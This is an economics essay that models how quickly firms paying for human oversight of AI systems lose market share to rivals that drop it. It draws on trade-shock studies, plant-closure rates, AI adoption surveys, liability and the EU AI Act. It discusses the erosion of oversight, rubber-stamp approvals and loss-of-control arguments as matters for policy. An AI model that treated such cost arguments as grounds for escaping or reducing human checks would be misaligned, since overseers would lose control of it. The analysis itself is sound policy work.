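In the 2000s many European manufacturers faced a rapid rise in Chinese imports. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied the effects on firms in twelve countries from 1996 to 2007 in *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016). Imports can rise because domestic firms are already failing, so the researchers also used the removal of quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Competition rose much more for products that had been under tight quotas than for those that had not.

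"Trade Induced Technical Change?" (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the European firms most exposed to Chinese imports took out more patents, used more computers and became more productive. Jobs also moved towards technologically advanced firms, which were less likely to close. The two effects were about equal in size and together accounted for roughly 14 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

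The finding about patents is in doubt. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) reported that it disappeared after corrections to the original analysis. David Autor and several co-authors (2020) found the opposite effect in the United States, where firms more exposed to import competition took out fewer patents and spent less on research. A firm that loses sales has less money for new projects, which could outweigh its greater need for them. This evidence weakens the case that import competition makes surviving firms more inventive, but it does not directly show whether they drop wasteful practices, which may require no research.

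### The iron ore mines

The threat of foreign competition can quickly change how a plant works. For nearly a century, mines in the United States and Canada had supplied the steelworks around the Great Lakes without foreign competition, because shipping ore from overseas cost too much. In the early 1980s the world steel market slumped, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. James Schmitz (2005) found that output per worker at the North American mines, which had hardly changed for a decade, then doubled in a few years.

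Most of the gain came from new work rules. Under the old labour contracts, many repairs were reserved for particular trades, so a machine operator might have to wait for a specialist to do a job he could have done himself. The mines employed more repair workers than they needed, and their machines stood idle too often. Once the contracts let operators do some repairs, the mines needed fewer people and ran their equipment for more of the day.

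Some mines closed, but the industry improved mainly because existing mines changed their work rules, not because better mines replaced them. Managers had presumably known what the old rules cost, but they had little reason to fight the unions over them while every local competitor had similar rules. When competition from Brazilian ore put the mines at risk of closing, both managers and unions stood to lose more by keeping the rules than by changing them.

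### How the speeds compare

The table shows how much productivity rose through each route. The figures are not strictly comparable, because those for Canada and the mines measure output per hour or per worker, and the others measure TFP. Chile's figures also include ordinary growth, while Canada's and Colombia's include only the estimated effect of the tariff cuts.

| Case | Time | Closure and shifts between plants | Improvement within plants |
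|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 7 years | 12.7% | 6.6%, partly from closures |
| Canada, hardest-hit industries | 8 years | about 7% | about 8% |
| Colombia | 5 years for closures | 2%, closures only | about 3% |
| Great Lakes iron ore | a few years | minor | most of a 100% gain |

Closure and reallocation added about 1.8 percent a year in Chile, 0.9 percent in Canada and 0.4 percent in Colombia. If the mines doubled their output per worker in five years, it grew by about 15 percent a year. Schmitz studied the mines because their recovery was so dramatic, so gains in most threatened industries are probably smaller. Still, a mine can adopt new work rules without building anything or finding a new customer, whereas an efficient plant needs time to build and to find customers before it can replace a weak one.

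None of these reforms exposed firms to unlimited competition. Canada kept its tariffs on goods from other countries, Colombia's effective tariffs still averaged about 30 percent from 1992 to 1998, and Chile temporarily raised its tariffs again during the 1980s. Removing protection completely might have closed weak plants faster. But many of the Canadian industries that lost the most protection had low profit margins, so their plants were less able to absorb a loss than plants in a typical industry.

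Some survivors also changed what they made. Trefler cites reports that American companies reorganized their Canadian plants to make fewer products, each for a wider market. When a plant drops its least efficient product line, its productivity rises even if it makes its remaining products exactly as before. A rival may have taken over the dropped line's customers. Some selection between products therefore appears in plant records as improvement within plants.

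## How fast firms with costly human oversight would lose ground at measured rates

Losing ten points of tariff protection affected a Canadian plant much as a 10 percent rise in its costs would have. A firm that keeps people checking its AI systems after its rivals have stopped would also have higher costs. The rates at which less productive plants close and shrink give a rough idea of how quickly such a firm would lose ground. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, so the figures below are original calculations. They apply rates from American factories to firms that may not be much like factories.

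### Turning oversight into a cost handicap

Suppose oversight makes up a share $h$ of a firm's total cost. A rival that drops it and changes nothing else has costs of $1-h$ for every dollar the firm spends, so the firm's cost handicap is

$$\frac{1}{1-h} - 1$$

and the gap in log points is $g = -\ln(1-h)$.

| Oversight's share of total cost | Cost handicap | Log gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.05 |
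| 10% | 11% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 400% | 1.61 |

The handicap is always larger than the share, because it compares the cost of oversight with the rival's smaller total.

*ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating what AI agents cost in software development, includes a formula for the human part. For a single task, it comes to

$$W\,(K D + r\,D_r)$$

where $W$ is the reviewer's hourly cost, $K$ the number of times someone checks the work, $D$ the hours each check takes, $r$ the share of outputs the reviewer rejects and $D_r$ the hours needed to put a rejected one right. Imagine an insurer whose AI system settles claims. If one person checks each claim for six minutes at $60 an hour, the check costs $6. If she rejects 5 percent of claims and spends half an hour on each of those, that adds $1.50. When everything else costs $100 a claim, the handicap is 7.5 percent.

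Delay adds to the handicap. If customers will pay $3 less for a claims service that answers a day later, the delay has the same effect on the insurer's sales and profit as $3 of extra cost, and the handicap rises to 10.5 percent. This conversion works only when customers would accept a discount for the delay. For example, a trading firm whose orders arrive too late can't compensate by charging less.

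### What human review costs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured the cost of reviewing individual tasks, but none of those discussed here measures oversight as a share of a firm's total cost. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

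In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do each task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's output took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, which implies a cost of about 76 cents a task. But when an expert reviewed each output and redid the ones that were worse than a person's, the process was only 1.18 times cheaper than leaving the task to the expert.

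An $86 check costs far more than the 76 cents of work it covers, but a firm also has other costs, such as premises, sales staff and software. If those came to $1,000 a task, reviewing every output would raise the firm's total cost per task by 9 percent. The increase would be 24 percent if other costs were $361, and about 100 percent if they were $85. The same check therefore becomes a larger handicap as a firm automates the rest of its work and its other costs fall. Routine checks would probably cost less than $86, because GDPval's graders were seeing each task for the first time.

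The effect is the same for cheaper tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared AI agents with people who charged an average of $24.79 a task. One agent cost $0.94 a task and another cost $2.39. A human check on each task costing $2.39, about a tenth of the average human charge, would double the cost of using the second agent.

Firms can also review only part of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 29.6 percent of the work with one system and 39.2 percent with the other. If a firm with $361 of other costs paid for an $86 check on those shares of its tasks instead of all of them, its handicap would fall from 24 percent to between 7 and 9 percent.

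Some forms of oversight need very few people. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty at any time to assist the company's 3,000 driverless vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. If an hour of that time cost $30 and everything else cost $20 a ride, oversight would raise the cost of a ride by about 4 percent. These staff advise the cars when something unusual happens, and requiring them to approve each decision would cost far more.

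At the other extreme, Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) reports that reviewers once did about 20 percent of the work on a draft or prototype and now do more than 80 percent. These figures are impressions from a panel discussion, not measurements, and they cover labour rather than total cost.

All these figures leave out what review saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI system's draft. In his main example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, while a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, his formulas give an average loss of 60 minutes a draft without checking. With the best amount of checking, about 12 minutes, the total falls to 18 minutes, including repairs and missed errors. Some checking reduces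 the total loss unless fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. At the 10 percent error rate, a firm that bears the losses from its own mistakes would gain by keeping oversight. Oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage if its AI rarely errs, if it checks more than it needs to, or if someone else bears the losses.

Better AI may not make oversight a smaller handicap. In Lijo's model, cutting the error rate to a tenth shortens the best checking time by only about 12 minutes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* points out that keeping reviewers alert costs more as errors become rarer. The handicap grows if a firm's other costs fall faster than its checking costs.

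Review also limits speed. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a GDPval task, and having an expert review the output made the process 25 times as long. Lijo calculates that a firm that reviews every output can be at most 3.6 times as fast as an expert working alone, however good the drafts are. A two-hour delay hardly matters for a report due next week, but a lender could lose a borrower who accepts the first offer.

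### Half-lives at the measured rate

The next step is to find how much faster a firm loses ground for each log point of extra cost. In the American plant records that Foster and colleagues used, one log point of lower productivity raised the yearly chance of closing by 6.0 percentage points and lowered survivors' growth by 4.1 points. About 92 percent of plants normally stayed open, so the extra closures remove 0.060/0.92, or 6.5 percent, of the plants that would otherwise have remained. Adding the slower growth of survivors gives a yearly rate of

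$$s = \frac{0.060}{0.92} + 0.041 = 0.106$$

If this rate holds every year, the size of the firms with oversight relative to their rivals after $t$ years is

$$R(t) = e^{-s\,g\,t}$$

and it halves in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{s\,g}$$

years. With a 10 percent handicap, for example, $g$ is 0.095, so the firms lose about 1 percent of their relative size a year.

The table also gives half-lives for a higher rate, 0.157, which is Foster and colleagues' estimate for overall growth. That estimate counts closures double and so exaggerates the loss of jobs. It still works as a high value, because 0.106 would rise to about that level if errors made up a third of the variance in measured productivity. The last two columns use the lower rate, 0.106, and start with firms that have half of the market.

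| Cost handicap | Half-life at 0.106 | Half-life at 0.157 | Market share after ten years | Years to fall from half the market to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 134 years | 90 years | 49% | 425 |
| 10% | 69 years | 46 years | 47% | 217 |
| 25% | 29 years | 20 years | 44% | 93 |
| 50% | 16 years | 11 years | 39% | 51 |
| 100% | 9 years | 6 years | 32% | 30 |

A half-life is the time it takes for the combined size of firms with oversight, relative to that of their rivals, to fall by half. If their market share is $x$, this relative size is $x/(1-x)$. Firms that start with half of the market are as large as their rivals combined. After one half-life they are half as large, which leaves them with a third of the market rather than a quarter.

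At these rates, a modest handicap would barely change a firm's share of output over a decade. In the industry of 100 firms imagined at the start, firms with an approval rule fell from half of output to a quarter in ten years. For market selection alone to cause that fall, their costs would have to be 2.8 times their rivals' at the lower rate and twice their rivals' at the higher rate.

The formula assumes that the handicap never changes and that new firms adopt oversight as often as established ones do. It also leaves out firms that drop oversight to survive, which could happen much faster.

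### How far off the rate could be

The closure estimate is the least certain part of $s$. In the industries with known prices, such as concrete and white bread, Foster and colleagues found about the same effect over five years as in the larger study over one year, so the yearly effect was about a fifth as large. Part of that difference comes from productivity gaps that fade, so for a lasting handicap the two estimates probably differ by a factor of two or three.

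The 0.106 figure may also be too high for a pure cost handicap because it measures the response to revenue productivity. In the industries with known prices, physical productivity affected closure only 54 percent as much as revenue productivity did, with demand held fixed. If the same proportion held for closure and growth everywhere, every half-life in the table would be about 85 percent longer. American plants' responses have also weakened since the 1980s, so an average for 1981 to 2010 probably overstates the current rate.

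Selection may also be faster than this, because many of the measured gaps are temporary. Suppose only half of the variance in measured productivity is lasting, and businesses respond only to that half. The regression estimate is then half of the true response to a lasting gap, and correcting for this doubles $s$ to 0.212. Recording errors have the same effect on the estimate, but most of them are already included in the temporary variation, so a separate correction would count them twice.

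Young firms also respond more strongly. About 15 percent of their plants close each year, and the separate estimates for these plants give a rate of 0.085/0.85 + 0.075 = 0.175.

| Assumption | Yearly rate $s$ | Half-life with a 10% handicap | Half-life with a 100% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure effect one-fifth as large | 0.054 | 135 years | 19 years |
| Plants of mature firms | 0.092 | 79 years | 11 years |
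| All plants | 0.106 | 69 years | 9 years |
| Errors make up a quarter of the variance | 0.141 | 51 years | 7 years |
| Plants of young firms | 0.175 | 42 years | 6 years |
| Half of the variance is lasting | 0.212 | 34 years | 5 years |
| Young firms, and half of the variance is lasting | 0.350 | 21 years | 3 years |

The fastest rate is more than six times the slowest. Even at the fastest rate, firms with a 10 percent handicap would take two decades to lose half their relative size.

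Canadian data, which are separate from these records, allow a rough check of the formula. In Trefler's draft estimates, output fell by 1.3 percent a year in the industries that lost about ten points of tariff protection. For a 10 percent handicap, the formula gives a yearly loss of 1.0 percent at the lower rate and 1.5 percent at the higher one. The Canadian figure falls between the two, which is encouraging, but it is a rough estimate.

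The records cannot support the formula for large handicaps. A 25 percent handicap is 0.6 standard deviations of productivity among the American plants, so many plants in the data have gaps of that size. A 100 percent handicap is 1.9 standard deviations and would move an average plant below about 97 percent of its industry. Some of the plants recorded that low are ordinary plants with bad data, and others presumably have loyal customers or a good location that makes up for their costs. A plant that really did cost twice as much to run, with nothing to make up for it, may have closed before appearing in many years of records.

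The estimates imply that doubling a plant's costs would raise its yearly chance of closing from 8 to only 12 percent, which seems far too low. If rivals charge $1.25 for something that costs them $1.00, a firm with costs of $2.00 loses 75 cents on every unit it sells at their price. Unless customers will pay much more for human oversight or an owner will cover the losses, the firm would probably run out of money well before the nine years in the table.

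### If firms settle at a smaller size

The half-life formula also assumes that a firm with a handicap keeps shrinking for as long as the handicap lasts. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) traces this idea to evolutionary economics, in which a firm's growth rate depends on how it compares with its competitors. Many other economists use models in which a firm's costs determine its size, so a handicap makes a firm shrink to a new size and stay there.

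In the usual version, which Fontanelli also describes, each firm sells its own variety of a product. With $\sigma$ again measuring how easily buyers switch between varieties, every firm does best by charging

$$p = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}\,c$$

where $c$ is its unit cost. A firm whose costs are 10 percent higher therefore charges 10 percent more. The quantity it sells is proportional to $p^{-\sigma}$, so its sales in dollars, price times quantity, are proportional to $p^{1-\sigma}$. Compared with a rival that is otherwise identical, its sales are

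$$\frac{S_{\text{firm}}}{S_{\text{rival}}} = \left(\frac{c_{\text{firm}}}{c_{\text{rival}}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma$ at 5, a firm whose costs are 10 percent higher than its rival's has $1.1^{-4} = 0.68$ of the rival's sales, or 32 percent less. If its costs are double the rival's, it has a sixteenth of the rival's sales, or 94 percent less.

A $\sigma$ of 5 describes fairly strong competition. In their industries with known prices, Foster and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent higher price reduced the quantity sold by 5.9 percent for concrete, 3.6 percent for coffee, 3.1 percent for white bread and only 1.2 percent for plywood. When buyers switch less easily, firms with oversight keep more of their sales. A handicap must reach 19 percent to halve a firm's sales with $\sigma$ at 5, and 41 percent with $\sigma$ at 3. In the model, a firm with a smaller handicap would never reach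 the half-life in the earlier table.

Fixed costs change this result because a smaller firm may no longer be able to pay them. With $\sigma$ at 5, the price formula leaves a firm with 20 percent of its sales after paying its unit costs. Suppose Westside, the bakery with the second baker who inspects every tray, sells $1,000 of bread a day before its rivals cut their costs. It has $200 left over, from which it pays $120 for rent and other fixed costs. A 10 percent handicap reduces its sales to $683 and the amount left over to $137, so it stays open with $17 of profit. At a 15 percent handicap only $114 is left, and it closes. The highest handicap it can survive is

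$$\left(\frac{200}{120}\right)^{1/4} - 1 = 14\%$$

If its fixed costs were only $50, it could survive a handicap of up to 41 percent.

Fixed costs vary among the firms in a group. The last column of the table assumes that these costs are evenly spread between zero and the most a firm could pay before the handicap. A 10 percent handicap then closes 32 percent of the firms and shrinks the rest by 32 percent, so the group loses 53 percent of its sales.

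| Cost handicap | Sales lost, $\sigma$ = 3 | Sales lost, $\sigma$ = 5 | Sales lost by the group with fixed costs, $\sigma$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 32% |
| 10% | 17% | 32% | 53% |
| 25% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 100% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

These are final losses, and the model doesn't include the time firms take to reach them. The measured rate gives one estimate. Without fixed costs, firms would reach the size the model predicts after

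$$\frac{\sigma - 1}{s}$$

years, which is 38 years with $\sigma$ at 5 and 19 years with $\sigma$ at 3. The size of the handicap drops out, because a larger one makes firms shrink faster but also gives them further to shrink. For the first two decades or so, the measured rate therefore predicts a smaller loss than the stable-size model does, and only later a larger one.

Firms might shrink faster than this in the first few years. Plants in the records have had time to adjust partly to most of their productivity gaps, but a firm whose rivals have just dropped oversight has not adjusted at all. Cooper and colleagues estimate surviving plants' response to surprises at 0.064 to 0.113. Using those estimates instead of 0.041 raises $s$ to between 0.13 and 0.18. If firms kept shrinking at that pace, they would reach the stable size for $\sigma$ = 5 in 22 to 31 years.

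## What could make human oversight disappear faster or slower than measured rates suggest

The half-lives calculated from plant records assume that a firm keeps its human oversight for as long as it stays in business. But a firm can also drop the oversight and keep its customers. Let $q$ be the share of an industry's output that firms produce under human oversight, and $m$ the yearly rate at which those firms drop it. Then

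$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -m\,q - s\,g\,q(1-q)$$

Here $g$ is the cost gap in log points, and $s$ (0.106 in the main estimate) is the yearly rate at which one log point of extra cost shrinks a firm relative to its rivals. The first term represents firms abandoning oversight, and the second represents market selection. Selection depends on $1-q$ because firms with oversight can lose business only to rivals without it. If every firm has oversight, selection cannot begin until one drops it.

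The table shows how many years the share under oversight would take to fall from 1 to one half.

| Yearly rate of dropping oversight | No selection | 10% cost handicap | 100% cost handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 31 | 19 |
| 5% | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

If firms abandon oversight at a rate of 10 percent and oversight imposes a 10 percent handicap, market selection shortens the time oversight takes to decline by only about two months. Firms that drop oversight account for about 98 percent of the decline, and would still account for 85 percent if oversight doubled a firm's costs.

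Owners have a reason to drop oversight long before their firms are in danger of closing. A firm with sales of $100 might have costs of $90, including $9 for oversight. At the measured rate, it would take about 60 years to lose half its size relative to rivals that don't pay for oversight. Dropping oversight would raise its profit this year from $10 to $19, provided nothing went wrong.

Treating $m$ as constant is a simplification. Firms often copy their rivals, so few drop a practice at first and many do later. If copying adds $b(1-q)$ to the yearly rate at which firms drop oversight, the equation gains a term $-b\,q(1-q)$, which has the same form as the selection term. Market shares alone therefore cannot show whether firms without oversight took their rivals' business or their rivals copied them. With $b$ at 0.3, copying would be about 30 times as strong as selection under a 10 percent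 handicap.

Past innovations give a rough idea of how fast firms can copy each other. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) followed twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, half of the large firms had adopted an innovation after 7.8 years, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 9 percent a year. The time ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, and innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and needed less investment. Dropping a human check needs almost no investment, so the practice could spread quickly once managers believed it was profitable.

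### How many firms use AI, and how many still check it

Firms have to use AI before they can stop checking it, and the table shows how fast they have adopted it. The EU figures come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), and the US figures from the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey, as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The German and Finnish figures come from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

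| | Earlier share of firms using AI | Later share | Net share of non-users that started, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 to 2025 | 13.5% | 20% | 8% |
| United States, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 10% |
| Germany, 2025 to 2026 | 26% | 37% | 15% |
| Finland, 2025 to 2026 | 38% | 55% | 27% |

The American series stops in early October because the Census Bureau, following an executive order, then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the next survey, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

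The measured level of adoption depends heavily on the question and the sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the Census Bureau's figure for use. Adoption is also much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Census data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October. Because $q$ is a share of output, these firms affect it more than their number suggests.

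Few firms report leaving decisions entirely to AI. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey of 3,500 businesses by the UK's technology department in early 2025, 84 percent of AI users said that people did at least some checking of the AI's outputs or decisions, 67 percent reported significant checking, and 2 percent reported none. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports similar results from a 2026 survey of small and medium-sized firms across the EU, in which 90 percent said that people take the decisions and 2 percent used fully automated systems.

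Suppose that every AI-using firm in Britain had checked its systems' work two years before the survey, and that 2 percent had since stopped. Then $m$ would be about 1 percent a year, and half of the oversight would disappear in about 70 years. That rate is a poor guide to the next decade because AI systems made many mistakes in early 2025, and firms that used AI for tasks such as drafting emails had little authority to hand over. Only 7 percent of the firms that used AI had agents, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

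Most AI use in American firms is still of that limited kind. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Among the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a few.

Programmers have gone further in letting AI agents act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. A programmer who ran four sessions each working day would reach 750 in about nine months. Some of the increase may be because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it before their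 750th session. Users who gave up step-by-step approval could still interrupt the agent.

Oversight can also fade without anyone deciding to end it, especially where it is a habit rather than a written rule. According to Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), 27 percent of Finnish firms had written down any rules or practices for using AI, about half as many as used it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of American small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on it. The owners were graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they don't represent small businesses in general.

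### Effects on growth and jobs so far

If AI already gave its users a large cost advantage, they should be growing faster than other firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

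Those expected gains are small compared with the existing gaps between firms. If oversight kept a firm from getting any of the 1.4 percent gain, the firm would shrink relative to its rivals by only about 0.15 percent a year at the measured rate. But the executives were forecasting averages, and a few firms may gain far more.

Bonney and colleagues found that American firms that used AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially. These firms were also more likely to have cut jobs because of AI, although only 2 percent of firms had done so. The correlation doesn't show that AI caused the better performance, since more productive firms are more likely to use AI in the first place, as Yotzov and colleagues found. These surveys also can't show whether firms that use AI close less often, because closed firms don't respond.

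### New firms and new owners

Companies that let AI systems run the business from the start could speed up selection. Measured rates reflect the cost of hiring and dismissing people, and a company that grows by buying more computing power avoids much of that cost. At the measured rate, a firm with a handicap takes decades to shrink to the size that the stable-size model predicts. If its rivals could expand without hiring, the firm would shrink as fast as its customers were willing to leave.

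Customers may not leave quickly, though. In the industries with known prices, even plants that had been open for about ten years sold much less than older ones that charged the same price. An AI-run insurer could have the capacity to settle a million claims on its first day, but it would still have to persuade people to buy its policies.

New firms entering at ordinary rates would reduce human oversight slowly. American establishments less than a year old employ about 3 percent of workers. If every newcomer started without oversight, and newcomers took 3 percent of output from existing firms each year, the share of output under oversight would halve in about 23 years. AI-run firms might grow much faster, but official statistics would be slow to show it. The Census Bureau's AI survey, for example, covers only businesses with employees.

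A takeover can also end oversight. Listed North American companies have a half-life of about ten years, so if every exit were a takeover and every buyer abolished the target's oversight, the share of listed companies with oversight would halve in that time. This is an upper limit on the effect of takeovers, since many buyers would keep the oversight. Investors can also end it by replacing the managers. In the Indian textile trial, good practices often lapsed when a new plant manager arrived, although no rival had forced the change.

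### Markets where a slow firm gets no business

If human oversight makes a firm too slow to compete at all, its disadvantage can't be described as a higher cost. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied two financial products that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper product and selling the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so a firm that required human approval for each of these trades would make none of them.

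Exchanges themselves changed almost as abruptly. At the start of 1997, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place at LIFFE, a London exchange where people shouted orders across a pit. By the end of 1998, nearly all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. Traders want to be where other traders are, so once the Frankfurt exchange had gained enough business, the rest followed quickly. In most other industries, such as baking, customers don't leave a firm because its other customers have left. LIFFE lost this business to selection because it traded in pits, and it survived by closing them and moving to electronic trading.

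People still supervise automated trading by setting limits in advance and halting a system when something goes wrong. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives a more general counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions on their behalf. Trading only partly supports this. The owners of trading firms still choose the software and its limits, but nobody reviews a trade before it happens.

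### Mistakes, insurance and liability

The power to stop a system can also be more valuable when the system is fast. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

A check pays for itself if

$$c < e\,d\,L$$

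where $c$ is the cost of the check, $e$ the share of outputs with an error, $d$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $L$ the loss that each missed error would cause the firm. Suppose an insurer pays $6 to have a person check a claim, the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, and a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000. If the AI system gets 1 percent of claims wrong, checking saves $8 a claim and the insurer keeps it. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, checking saves only $4. An insurer that looked only at its own costs would then drop it.

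Legal liability can reverse that choice by making the firm pay for harm to other people. If each wrong decision also costs the customer $1,000 and the insurer must compensate her, $L$ rises to $2,000 and checking again saves $8 a claim. Liability does little to preserve checking when payouts are small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a bereavement fare. If a check cost one dollar a conversation and every error led to a payout of that size, checking would save money only if more than one conversation in 800 contained an error.

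A firm's insurer may require human checks, charge more without them, or refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion bears the full loss from an AI mistake, which gives it more reason to check.

Customers can protect oversight if they will pay more for it than it costs, as with Westside's inspected bread. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 49 percent of firms in the EU survey did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. A supplier of personnel software could lose sales to those firms if it removed the human decision-maker. But distrust in a survey is weaker evidence of demand for oversight than customers paying more for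 it, and the distrust may fade as the systems improve.

### Laws that bind every rival

A law that requires all competitors to keep human oversight removes the cost disadvantage of keeping it. If every insurer in a country must have a person check claims, prices rise to cover the cost, and no insurer loses customers to a rival that doesn't check. The EU AI Act does this for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. Firms that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

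These duties have not yet taken effect. Most were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Most business decisions, such as what to stock or which supplier to use, are not on the high-risk list.

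Other EU laws leave gaps too. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the AI Act, the data protection regulation and the directive on platform work each protect workers, but none covers every automated system that ordinary employers use to manage staff. They want a planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers about new technology improved their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalize from, and consultation is less demanding than reviewing every decision, but the result suggests that some forms of human involvement sacrifice little productivity.

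Mowshowitz doubts that such laws would hold. He expects oversight rules to be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from competition between countries. He also questions whether overseers would do any good if they didn't understand the decisions and knew they might lose their jobs for slowing the AI down. A clerk who signs 500 approvals an hour could satisfy a badly written rule without overseeing anything. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring oversight to be effective, but an inspector would find effectiveness hard to judge in a firm with no written procedure.

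Foreign competition also weakens rules that require human oversight, though less for services than for goods. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, so an insurer couldn't escape it by moving its software abroad. But a foreign manufacturer could let AI run its factory without human oversight and sell the goods in Europe.

### How much time governments have

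Market selection alone would leave governments plenty of time to legislate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main oversight duties will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later. In that time, selection would reduce the market share of firms with a 10 percent handicap from half to about 48 percent. If firms also dropped oversight at 10 percent a year, nearly half of the oversight would be gone before such a law took effect.

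Firms may also act on what they expect their rivals to do, well before they lose any business. The iron ore mines changed their work rules within a few years once foreign competition threatened them. In interviews for DSIT, many businesses that used AI said they had adopted it mainly to stay competitive, and one called it "Imperative to survival". They thought most businesses already used AI, although the survey put the share at 16 percent. Most adopters took only about a year to go from considering AI to using it.

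Firms also tend to carry out their plans. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of American firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI half a year later, and actual use had risen to roughly that share by mid-year. A survey asking firms when they plan to stop checking their AI systems could therefore give a government some warning before closures and market shares changed much.

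So far, the fear of falling behind has led firms to use AI much more than it has led them to stop checking it. Some British businesses that used AI felt they had to adopt it, but 84 percent of all the users in that group still had people check at least some of its work. They could do both because most used AI to write text, which is quick to check. Checking is harder to keep up when a system makes thousands of decisions a day, because a firm then has to pay for many more reviewers or review only a sample.
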